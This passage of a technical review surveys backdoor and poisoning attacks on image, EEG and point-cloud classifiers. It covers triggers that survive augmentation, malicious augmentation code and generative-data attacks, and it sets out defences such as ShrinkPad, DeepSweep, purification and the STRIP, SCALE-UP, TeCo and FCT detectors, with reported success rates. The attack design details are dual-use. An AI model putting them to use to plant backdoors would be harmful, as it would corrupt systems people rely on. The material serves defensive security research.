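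Chen, Wu and Wang also changed how the classifier was trained, while still using an encoder trained without labels. They trained the classifier on images that their FCT metric had marked as clean, and trained it away from those marked as poisoned. The ASR for the blended and sinusoidal triggers fell to 0%. This suggests that the poisoned labels had linked these triggers to the target class when the original classifier was trained, and that an encoder that retains a trigger does little harm without such a link.

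Training had to leave out the labels to block even the patch trigger. Supervised contrastive training also uses augmented copies, but it pulls together different images with the same label, including patched trucks labelled "bird" and real birds. With this method, the patch trigger's ASR was 99.9%. Clean accuracy averaged 93.4%, compared with 84.7% for SimCLR, so protection against patches came with a drop of nearly nine points.

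A defence called DBD also starts with an encoder trained without labels, then uses each sample's loss to decide which labels to trust. Its average ASR in the same CIFAR-10 tests was 96.4%. Chen, Wu and Wang attribute this to DBD's failure to tell poisoned samples from clean ones, though they were comparing it with their own defence.

### Backdoors in encoders trained without labels

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the encoder without false labels, by putting the trigger on images of one class in the data that the encoder's developer collects. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a trigger patch at random positions on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. After training the encoder, they added a simple classifier trained on a small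 set of clean, correctly labelled images.

Saha and colleagues reported how many patched test images the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class, averaged over ten pairs of class and trigger. Dividing these counts by the 4,950 test images from other classes gives the ASRs. The three training methods that pull augmented copies together had average ASRs of 9% (MoCo v2), 17% (MSF) and 29% (BYOL), compared with less than 0.5% for clean encoders. The results varied widely between pairs. For BYOL, the ASR ranged from 6% with a vacuum cleaner as the target class to 74% with a gas mask.

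Two older methods that don't compare augmented copies were almost unaffected. Jigsaw, which trains a network to put scrambled image pieces in order, and RotNet, which trains it to recognise how far an image has been rotated, both had ASRs of just over 1%, close to their rates without poisoning. But their clean accuracy was only about 20%, compared with 50% to 62% for the vulnerable methods. A masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, had an ASR of under 2% and good accuracy. However, Saha and colleagues retrained that whole network on clean labelled images, which may have weakened the backdoor.

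They also tested whether the backdoor forms because the encoder matches a patched copy with an unpatched one. When they allowed the trigger patch in only one of the two copies, the average count for MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52. This fits the SimCLR result. The encoder learns to ignore a patch that appears in one copy, but it can easily match two copies that both contain the patch. Because the attacker put the patch on only one class, the patch then becomes evidence for that class.

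Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and compared three triggers that differ in how well they survive augmentation: a patch in a fixed corner, a patch in random positions and a faint repeating pattern across the whole image. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each trigger, where chance is about 10%.

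| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Patch in random positions | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Pattern across the whole image | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |

The corner patch failed completely, and the pattern that cropping cannot remove worked best. When that pattern was stronger at test time than in training, its attack success rate with SimCLR reached 99%.

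To explain why invariance helps the attacker, Li, Pang and colleagues use a simplified model in which the features of a triggered image are a mixture of the image's features and the trigger's:

features(*x* with trigger) = (1 − α) · features(*x*) + α · features(trigger).

Contrastive training increases the similarity between two augmented copies of this image. That similarity has three parts: bird with bird, weighted (1 − α)²; trigger with trigger, weighted α²; and bird with trigger, weighted 2α(1 − α). With α = 0.2, the weights are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32, so about a third of the similarity that training increases is between the target class and the trigger. The attack needs no labels because the invariance objective alone links the two.

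The model also predicts that a trigger can be too strong, because its features then displace the bird's. To test this, Li, Pang and colleagues looked at the 100 nearest neighbours of each triggered input in latent space. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of neighbours from the target class rose from 0% to 100% and then fell back to 0%. The ASR also rose and then fell, but with a lag. In a supervised network, the ASR stayed near 100% however strong the trigger became.

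Some remedies do work on encoders. Adding enough random noise to the training images, itself a form of augmentation, reduced the ASR of the repeating pattern to 16% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Weaker noise left the ASR high, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much is enough. Saha and colleagues instead trained a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one on clean images. Using a quarter of the dataset, this cut the average number of false assignments from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%.

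Finding the poisoned images and retraining without them loses less accuracy, at least for patches. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder on the poisoned data, used it to search for images with the patch, removed them and trained again. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 38.2% to 63.7%, close to the 64.6% of a clean model.

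### Brain signals and 3D objects

Few studies have tested augmentation outside photography, and they give little support to it as a general defence. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in networks that classify electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of electrical activity on the scalp. Their trigger was a faint, regularly repeating pulse, and the poisoning rate was 5%. They tested three networks on four datasets with four augmentations: adding noise, rescaling the signal, shifting its frequencies and weakening some channels.

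When the poisoned samples were chosen at random, augmentation made the attack slightly more successful on the whole. The ASR, averaged over the twelve combinations of network and dataset, was 59% without augmentation, 59% with frequency shifts, 63% with noise, 66% with rescaling and 68% with weakened channels.

Frequency shifts helped in some cases. For the DeepCNN network, they reduced the ASR from 79% to 49% on one dataset and from 62% to 34% on another. This makes sense for a trigger defined by its rhythm, which noise and rescaling leave intact. But for a smaller network on a third dataset, the same augmentation raised the ASR from 33% to 68%. Jiang and colleagues also kept the original poisoned recordings alongside the augmented copies in the training set, so the networks still trained on every unaltered trigger. Replacing the originals, as mixup and CutMix usually do, would have been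 a stronger test.

In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) studied point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space and are used by self-driving vehicles. They tested a poisoning attack with no trigger, not a backdoor. The attacker deleted half the points from some training objects of one class, and the researchers counted how many more intact test objects of that class the classifier then missed.

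They compared training on the original objects with training on objects produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to imitate its training data. When the attacker had damaged 40% of the objects, the additional misses amounted to 5.8% of all test objects without the GAN and 17.6% with it, or about 35 and 106 of the 300 test objects in the affected class. The GAN had learned from the damaged objects and reproduced the damage in the new ones. This is evidence that generated data can spread poisoning, but it doesn't show whether a GAN would also preserve a trigger.

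### When the augmentation carries the backdoor

All the defences so far rely on the augmentation code being trustworthy. Developers often take this code from public libraries. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *Augmentation Backdoors* that malicious augmentation code can plant a backdoor even when the original dataset is clean. They tested three versions of the attack.

The simplest attack uses an ordinary transformation as the trigger. The code transforms some of the images and changes their labels. On CIFAR-10, the network then assigned every test image rotated by 45 degrees to the target class, while clean accuracy stayed at its normal level of about 94%. Blurring worked just as well. The network learns to react to a change that augmentation normally teaches it to ignore. Rance and colleagues argue that further augmentation would be a weak defence because it doesn't undo the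 original transformation, though they did not test this.

Another version hides the backdoor in the weights of a GAN that generates extra training images. Reading the code doesn't reveal the backdoor, but the generated images look wrong for their labels. The attack also noticeably reduces clean accuracy, which fell from 99% to 83% in the most successful attack on handwritten digits.

The version hardest to see in the data changes no labels and produces only images that the genuine augmentation could have produced. It is based on AugMix, which combines several simple transformations with random settings. The malicious code chooses settings that make training on the images have nearly the same effect on the network as training on poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, up to 95.8% of triggered inputs were classified as the target class, and clean accuracy fell by almost five points. A developer could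 find this backdoor by reading the code, but not by looking at the images.

Generated images are also becoming a common form of augmentation, particularly for small datasets. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, added images from a diffusion model to six small datasets and poisoned a fifth of the target class. Most existing clean-label attacks worked less well on the generated images than on natural ones. The average ASR of the COMBAT attack, for instance, fell from 22.7% to 7.9%.

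Xiang and colleagues attribute this to how recognisable the poisoned images remain. On one dataset, a clean network's average confidence in the true class was 0.33 for poisoned natural images and 0.45 for poisoned generated ones. A network is less likely to learn the trigger when it can easily recognise the object, as Turner and colleagues had found with patched birds. On a dataset of pets, however, the two figures were almost equal and the existing attacks still weakened, so recognisability can't be the whole explanation.

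Placing the trigger in the internal representation from which the generator produces the picture was far more effective. The ASR averaged 71.7%, ranging from 39.9% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98.3% on a reduced version of CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy hardly changed. A defence that uses another diffusion model to clean the training images reduced the ASR by 16 to 21 points on three datasets but left it above 50% on all three. When 20 people tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five, they did no better than chance, choosing wrongly 80% of the time.

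## Does transforming an input before prediction disable the trigger?

Transforming an input disables a trigger only if the network did not learn to react to the transformed trigger. Flipping an image can disable a patch in one corner this way, and it barely reduces accuracy. Flipping does not affect a symmetrical trigger, and an attacker who varies the trigger during training can make the backdoor work despite both flipping and shrinking. Stronger transformations disable more triggers but also damage clean images.

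Predicting on *T*(*x*) gives the user an answer for every input, whereas a detector rejects some. Li and colleagues, who proposed this defence, define the *transformation robustness* of an attack as the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after the transformation. In the running example, where *p*(*x*) is the image with the patch added, this is

transformation robustness = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*p*(*x*))) = bird | the true class of *x* is not bird ].

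The defender wants this figure to be near 0. But a transformation that made every image unrecognisable could also achieve that, so the figure means little without the accuracy on transformed clean images.

### Moving a patch

Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a backdoor triggered by a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner of the image, then moved the patch at test time. Moving it two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels in the patch also weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them made no difference.

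A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so the transformation has to change the whole image. Li and colleagues tested a left-right flip and a method they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels, places it at random in a frame of the original size and fills the rest with black. Shrinking a CIFAR-10 image by four pixels leaves it 28 pixels across, with 25 possible positions in the frame. The trigger patch moves and shrinks slightly. The table gives their results for a ResNet-34.

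| Attack | ASR: none | ASR: flip | ASR: ShrinkPad | Clean accuracy: none | Clean accuracy: flip | Clean accuracy: ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Faint patch | 100% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| Label-consistent | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 89.9% |

The flip failed against the label-consistent attack because that trigger is symmetrical. Its mirror image is the same pattern in the same place, so the network receives the trigger it was trained on. ShrinkPad moves and resizes a symmetrical pattern like any other, but it lowered accuracy by about three points. Shrinking by only two pixels was less reliable, with an ASR of 24% on this network and 67% on another (VGG-19).

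Changes that leave the trigger in place were much less effective. When Li and colleagues added enough random noise to reduce clean accuracy to 36%, the patch still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation left the ASR above 92% for all three attacks.

These tests may make backdoors look more fragile than they are. Li and colleagues randomly cropped the training images before adding the patch, so the network trained on the patch in only one position. A victim training on poisoned images would normally crop and flip them after the patch had been added. The patch would then appear in slightly different positions and in both corners, so flipping the input at test time would probably do little to disable the trigger.

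### Triggers that vary during training

Li and colleagues also adapted the attack to this defence by transforming the poisoned training images, so that the trigger appeared in many positions and sizes. The network learns to react to all of them, so transforming an input no longer makes its trigger unfamiliar. On the ResNet-34, the ASR of both patch attacks was still 99.5% or higher after flipping or ShrinkPad. For the label-consistent attack, the ASR under ShrinkPad rose from 4.8% to 98.7%. To check that the black borders hadn't become a trigger themselves, Li and colleagues transformed the clean training images in the same way.

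Varying the trigger makes the attack slightly less effective when there is no defence. The varied label-consistent trigger had an ASR of 96.4% on the ResNet-34 and 86.0% on the VGG-19, compared with 98.7% and 95.6% for the static one. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned samples in that attack, since a more varied trigger takes more examples to learn.

The ASR dropped sharply when the defender shrank images by more than the four pixels the attacker used in training. However, the defender doesn't know how much variation the attacker used, and shrinking images more lowers clean accuracy further.

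A camera produces the same kind of variation, because a sticker on a real object appears at different sizes and positions as the distance and angle change. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed patched CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with a static patch did not assign the photographs to the target class, but the one trained with a varied patch did so for all of them. They used only a few photographs, but the result makes sense. An attacker who wants a trigger to work in front of a camera already needs one that tolerates movement and resizing, and such a trigger would also tend to survive ShrinkPad.

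### Fine-tuning the network as well

If the defender can change the network's weights, the transformations can be much stronger. *DEEPSWEEP* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searched 71 image transformations for ones that weaken backdoors but leave clean images recognisable. It kept six: three median filters, which smooth an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood; a lens-like distortion; a version of ShrinkPad; and a random combination of shifting, rotating and scaling.

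In DeepSweep, the resulting defence, the defender first fine-tunes the suspect network for five epochs on 10,000 clean images altered by all six transformations. At prediction time, every input passes through three of them: two median filters and one that randomly shifts, rotates and scales the image. Qiu and colleagues compared DeepSweep with simpler defences on eight attacks, three of which they had used to choose the transformations.

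| Defence | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| Flip | 41.7% | 82.8% |
| ShrinkPad | 50.2% | 83.7% |
| DeepSweep | 5.3% | 83.1% |

Results for the simple transformations vary widely around their averages. ShrinkPad cut the ASR to 1.5% for a square patch on a face-recognition network but left it at 100% for a faint watermark across CIFAR-10 images. Flipping reduced clean accuracy on traffic signs from 96% to 54%, presumably because a mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign.

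DeepSweep needs both of its stages, fine-tuning the network and transforming its inputs. When Qiu and colleagues applied all six transformations to the inputs of a face-recognition network without fine-tuning it, clean accuracy fell from 96% to 40% and the watermark trigger still had an ASR of 36%. With the full method, accuracy was 91% and the ASR 1%. Fine-tuning alone also stopped the watermark, but it left the ASR of a square patch on the same dataset at 100%. The defender needs clean data and access to the weights, so a customer who only rents the classifier can't use DeepSweep.

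Qiu and colleagues consider an adaptive attack on DeepSweep "possible but difficult", because some of the transformations are random and the attacker can't predict their exact effect. They suggest choosing at random among several sets of transformations to make it harder, but they did not test an adaptive attack. Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that randomness makes the attack difficult, because training on randomly varied triggers defeated ShrinkPad, which is also random. Fine-tuning may be the bigger obstacle, since it changes the network after the attacker has finished.

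### Matching the transformation to the trigger

In *INK*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested four of DeepSweep's six transformations, as well as random noise, against several attacks, without fine-tuning the network. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 for three triggers. WaNet warps the image slightly, LIRA adds a faint pattern that the attacker optimises during training, and INK, the paper's own attack, raises the variance of the image's brightness.

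| Transformation | WaNet | LIRA | INK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| Random noise | 58.9% | 13.5% | 99.3% |
| Lens-like distortion | 62.4% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 39.5% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| Shrinking and padding | 51.9% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| Shrinking and median filter | 39.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

Every transformation weakened WaNet's warping trigger, but none disabled it. LIRA still worked after every transformation except noise. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LIRA's attacker, who controls training and had already included several augmentations, but not noise. The effect of a transformation on a given trigger can also depend on the dataset. On traffic signs, noise cut WaNet's ASR to 3% but left LIRA's at 85%.

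INK survives because its trigger has no position or shape. The variance measures how widely the brightness values *g*ᵢ of an image's *n* pixels spread around their average *m*:

variance = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ − *m*)².

Flipping an image reverses the order of its pixels but doesn't change their average or variance. Four pixels with values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have an average of 5 and a variance of 20/3 in either order. Shifts and mild distortions also keep most pixel values and only rearrange them. Evening out the contrast would be the natural way to counter this trigger, but none of the five transformations does this.

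Another kind of trigger changes the strength of a few chosen frequencies. These are the wave patterns, from broad to very fine, that add up to form an image, and altering a few of them can be invisible to people. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door!*, found that two common forms of processing, JPEG compression and an autoencoder, almost completely disabled such a trigger on CIFAR-10. JPEG compression saves space by storing the strengths of these patterns less precisely. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, losing some detail. With 20% JPEG compression, the ASR fell to almost zero.

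The protection disappeared when the network had also learned the backdoor from compressed copies. The ASR then stayed above 80% beyond 25% compression, by which point clean accuracy had dropped by 10%. As with the varied patches, this attack needed more poisoned samples. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the ASR on unprocessed images was 72% for the ordinary backdoor and 18% for one trained on compressed copies. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASRs were 99% and 96%.

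### When the trigger is itself a rotation or a shift

A transformation can also be the trigger, as in the malicious augmentation code of Rance and colleagues. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors triggered by rotating an image by a particular angle or shifting it by a particular distance. At a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR exceeded 99.5% for both triggers on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. The ASR fell considerably at other angles and distances, although values close to the chosen one sometimes worked. In phone photographs of real traffic signs, the network assigned every sign at the chosen angle to the target class and classified the others correctly.

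A defender who randomly rotates or shifts inputs may move a triggered input away from the attacker's setting, but may also move a clean input onto it and activate the backdoor by accident.

In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied rotation triggers in more detail. Four mislabelled stop signs, 0.01% of the training set, were enough to make a network misclassify 69% of stop signs rotated by 45 degrees as a speed-limit sign. With 0.05% of the training set poisoned, the ASR was 94% on photographs of a real stop sign tilted to that angle. The backdoors responded to a range of angles, so the attacker doesn't need to position the sign exactly. Even the most severe JPEG compression and noise in their tests lowered the ASR on these photographs by no more than 10%, while blurring lowered it by about 30%. All three degrade an image's detail but don't change the sign's angle.

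Training with random rotations can move a rotation backdoor to other angles instead of removing it. Suppose the poisoned samples are rotated by 30 degrees and training then rotates every image by up to 45 degrees either way. Poisoned samples then appear at angles from −15 to 75 degrees, and clean images from −45 to 45. Only poisoned samples appear between 45 and 75 degrees, so the network can still learn to associate those angles with the target class. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the ASR at 30 degrees fell to almost zero, but the range of angles with an ASR of at least 50% moved from 25–45 degrees to 65–80 degrees.

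Training on rotations through the full circle brought the attack success rate close to zero at every angle. Wu and colleagues expect this training to reduce clean accuracy, especially on traffic signs, where rotating a sign can change its meaning.

### Purifying inputs in 2025 and 2026

Many recent defences damage the input more heavily, by blurring the image, adding noise or hiding parts of it. They then use a generative model to restore a natural-looking picture, which is meant to rebuild the object but not the trigger.

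Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, show that repair does not remove the conflict between security and accuracy. They applied ShrinkPad and a defence based on a masked autoencoder to a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10. As they increased the strength of either transformation, the ASR fell, but so did clean accuracy. They also prove a bound on how far the network's output can move:

average distance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≤ 2α√*K* · *W*.

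Here *f* gives the probabilities of all *K* classes, and *W* is the smallest average distance the features must move to turn their distribution before the transformation into the one after it. The factor α depends on how closely the transformed images are tied to the originals. If a transformation barely changes the features of triggered inputs, *W* is small and the network will keep predicting the target class. A large *W* allows the prediction to change but doesn't guarantee that it will. The defender therefore wants a transformation that moves the features of triggered inputs but not those of clean inputs, without knowing which inputs are triggered.

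Their own defence, REFINE, avoids part of this conflict by changing what the outputs mean. The defender reassigns the labels, so that the network's "frog" output might now stand for "truck", and trains a module to transform images to match the new labels. The transformation therefore no longer has to keep the features of clean images unchanged. Chen and colleagues report that REFINE also resisted the adaptive attacks they tried. However, the defender needs unlabelled images like those in the original training set.

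Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten simple transformations on five attacks and found that shrinking an image and enlarging it again lowered the ASR most. Their defence, Lite-BD, does this with a pretrained network that restores detail as it enlarges the image. If the predicted label doesn't change, Lite-BD removes one band of frequencies at a time and checks the label again. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with ShrinkPad, ZIP and SampDetox. ZIP blurs the image and SampDetox adds noise to it, and both then repair it with a diffusion model.

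| ASR after the defence | ShrinkPad | ZIP | SampDetox | Lite-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 patch | 49.5% | 100% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| Blended picture | 29.9% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 59.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 0.1% | 92.0% | 30.7% | 35.6% |
| Frequency pattern (LF) | 96.8% | 74.8% | 40.0% | 1.6% |
| Average of ten attacks | 39.0% | 40.4% | 29.4% | 7.2% |
| *Average clean accuracy (93.3% without defence)* | 69.6% | 87.9% | 77.9% | 88.2% |

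Both diffusion-based defences failed against the plain patch, which is usually the easiest trigger to remove. Miah and Bi suggest that a 6×6 patch is large enough for the diffusion model to reconstruct along with the rest of the picture. ShrinkPad almost eliminated the stripes but barely affected the LF pattern.

ShrinkPad also reduced accuracy far more here than in the original tests. Li and colleagues had trained their networks on padded and randomly cropped images, which may have prepared the networks for shrunken images. On traffic signs, ShrinkPad's average ASR was 17%, but clean accuracy was only 8%. Lite-BD also did worse on that dataset, with an ASR of 20% on average and 54% for the patch.

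Two papers from autumn 2026 try to make purification more selective. *SemPurify* (2026) notes that two earlier purification methods work poorly against triggers spread over the whole image, and proposes one that takes the image's meaning into account. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes TRIM, a defence that divides the image into regions, tests how much each suspicious region influences the prediction, and purifies only the content that seems to belong to a trigger. This leaves most of a clean image unchanged, and the defender needs only the network's predictions. But some triggers, such as a rotation or a change in overall contrast, affect the whole image, so there is no separate region to purify.

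## How can comparing an input with altered copies reveal a trigger?

Altering an image usually affects the trigger and the object differently, and a detector can measure the difference. Some detectors look for inputs where the alteration changes the model's output unusually little, and others look for inputs where it changes the output unusually strongly. Each sign is reliable only for some combinations of trigger and alteration.

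These methods use the altered copies only to decide whether to accept the input, so they can damage the copies heavily, whereas purification has to produce a usable image.

### STRIP: blending in other pictures

A trigger that works on every image is convenient for an attacker. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect the trigger, since it should still work when another image is overlaid on the input.

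STRIP makes *N* copies of the input and blends each one with a different clean image, drawn at random from a held-out set. It runs the network on every blend and computes the entropy of the class probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, which measures how unsure the network is:

entropy of one blend = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

STRIP averages the entropy over the *N* blends and flags the input if this score is below a threshold. If the network gives a blend of a clean truck and a frog 50% for "truck" and 50% for "frog", the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives a blend of a patched truck and a frog 99.9% for "bird" and 0.1% for "frog", the entropy is only 0.01 bits.

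STRIP needs the network's class probabilities and a small set of clean images, but not the network's weights or any example of the trigger. Its score is the network's average uncertainty across the blends, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the network classified one blend as a frog and the next as a ship, both with high confidence, the score would be close to 0, as it would for a triggered input. STRIP therefore works only if blending makes the network uncertain about clean images, and it isn't enough for the predicted class to vary between blends.

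To choose the threshold, the operator scores some clean images and treats the scores as normally distributed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation was 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold here is about 0.27. Gao and colleagues used 0.28.

The STRIP tests used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs on each of several networks, with 100 blends per input. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. On handwritten digits, it missed none of those with a heart-shaped trigger and 1.85% of those with a small square. For one small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest score of any clean image was 0.029, while the highest score of any triggered input was below 0.00000001.

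STRIP also detected a trigger made of a faint cartoon picture blended over the whole image, but the margin between clean and triggered scores was much smaller. The lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest triggered score was 0.0024. A threshold between the two would classify all these inputs correctly, but an operator who has never seen the trigger can't know where that gap lies.

Using fewer blends saves time, and on traffic signs ten were enough to separate clean and triggered inputs completely. Checking an input then took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. Gao and colleagues restricted their claims to triggers that work on any image, and later attacks exploited that restriction.

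### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

Many online services return only a label, without probabilities. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for this situation. It builds on the earlier finding that brightening a trigger patch doesn't weaken it. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value by the same number *n*. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and any result above 1 becomes 1.

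The score is called scaled prediction consistency, or SPC. It is the share of multiplied copies that keep the original label:

SPC(*x*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ over *n* in *S* of 1[ *f*(*n* · *x*) = *f*(*x*) ].

Here *S* is a set of multipliers, for example {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}, and 1[…] is 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they don't. If the model labels the original input "bird", four of the five copies "bird" and the fifth "frog", the SPC is 4/5 = 0.8. SCALE-UP flags inputs whose SPC exceeds a threshold. With five multipliers, the score has only six possible values, so the operator can't adjust the false-alarm rate finely.

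The running example shows why a trigger might survive. Multiplying by 11 turns every pixel above 0.09 white, which erases most of the truck in the image. But a patch of pure black and pure white pixels doesn't change, since 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the patch in the original experiments had random pixel values and some of the other triggers were faint changes to the whole image.

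The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10. One version of SCALE-UP uses no clean data, and the other uses 100 clean images per class to correct for differences between classes in how often clean images keep their labels. The last column gives the results when Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise instead of multiplying the pixel values.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, no clean data | SCALE-UP, clean data | Noise, no clean data |
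|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.816 |
| Patch varied during training | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Optimised faint pattern, clean-label | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.698 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.497 |
| Sample-specific | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.421 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.724 |

Adding noise detects patches about as well as multiplication does, but it does no better than chance on the warp and the sample-specific trigger. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network's response to faint, image-wide triggers is less robust to noise. The rule "flag whatever stays the same" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the alteration.

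Sending all the copies through the network together slowed prediction by only about 5%. Guo and colleagues trained most of the attacked networks without augmentation. False alarms would probably be more common with a network trained on strongly brightened images.

They also offer a theorem to explain the effect. It replaces the network with kernel regression, in which every training image votes for its own label and nearby images count for more. The weight of training image *x*ᵢ in the vote on an input *z* is

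*K*(*z*, *x*ᵢ) = exp(−2γ‖*z* − *x*ᵢ‖²),

where γ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With *N*_b clean and *N*_p poisoned training images, the theorem states that, for a triggered input *x*′ and every *n* ≥ 1,

*f*(*n* · *x*′) → target class as *N*_p → *N*_b.

In the proof, a poisoned training image tends to be closer to *n* · *x*′ than a clean one because it contains the same trigger as *x*′. If there are equal numbers of each, the poisoned images account for more than half of the vote.

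The limit requires half the training set to be poisoned, but the main experiments poisoned only 5% to 10%. At 10%, there are nine clean images for every poisoned one, so poisoned images would need nine times the average weight of clean ones to make up half the vote. In the running example, which has 75 poisoned samples, they would need 666 times the weight. The target class can win with less than half the vote if the other votes are split among many classes, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. The proof also leaves out the clipping of pixel values at 1.

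The case for SCALE-UP therefore rests on its experiments. In one of them, a patch trigger with a poisoning rate of only 0.4% had an attack success rate (ASR) below 70%. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 for triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded, and above 0.8 for all triggered inputs.

### TeCo: comparing many kinds of damage

STRIP and SCALE-UP each use one preselected type of alteration. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, which instead compares how 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, affect the model's label for an input, each at five levels of severity. Like SCALE-UP, TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels and no clean images.

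For each corruption, TeCo raises the severity step by step and records the first level at which the predicted label differs from the original one. If the label never changes, it records a 6. The score is the standard deviation of the recorded levels *s*₁ to *s*_K, where *s̄* is their average:

score = √( (1/*K*) Σₖ (*s*ₖ − *s̄*)² ).

Here is the calculation for two made-up inputs and five corruptions.

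| Input | Noise | Blur | Fog | Contrast | JPEG | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Triggered truck | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

For the clean truck, the squared differences from the average are 0.16, 0.16, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.36. Their mean is 0.24, and its square root is about 0.5. For the triggered truck, the squared differences are 4.84, 7.84, 1.44, 7.84 and 4.84, with a mean of 5.36 and a square root of about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, TeCo would accept the clean truck and flag the triggered one.

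The two inputs have almost the same average, so a detector that measured only overall stability could not separate them. TeCo measures how unevenly an input withstands different corruptions. An input that withstood all five would have the levels 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6 and a score of 0, so TeCo would accept it even if STRIP flagged it as suspiciously stable.

Liu and colleagues based the method on how five attacks responded to image corruptions. As they made the corruptions more severe, accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate for most corruptions, but the ASR fell quickly under some and hardly at all under others. They hypothesise that the network learns a shortcut from the trigger to the target class, and that this shortcut withstands only certain kinds of corruption.

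In tests on seven attacks, five datasets and four architectures, with a poisoning rate of 10%, TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, its AUROC ranged from 0.868 for a sample-specific trigger to 0.953 for LIRA. The lowest value in the comparison, 0.682, was for the ordinary patch on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

These figures don't reflect how hard it was to choose a threshold without clean data. With the threshold fixed at 1, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly on average. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it ranked inputs very well for a convolutional network, with an average AUROC of 0.969, but the threshold was in the wrong place, so only 65% of decisions were correct.

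TeCo also takes a lot of computation, since it may need 75 extra predictions for a single input. Liu and colleagues found that it still worked well with fewer severity levels, which reduces the number of predictions proportionally.

### FCT: measuring how far the features move

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned samples before anyone uses the network. This is the purpose of FCT, short for feature consistency towards transformations, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the paper that also contains the SimCLR experiments described earlier. It measures the squared distance between the latent representations of an image and its altered copy:

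FCT(*x*) = ‖features(*x*) − features(*T*(*x*))‖².

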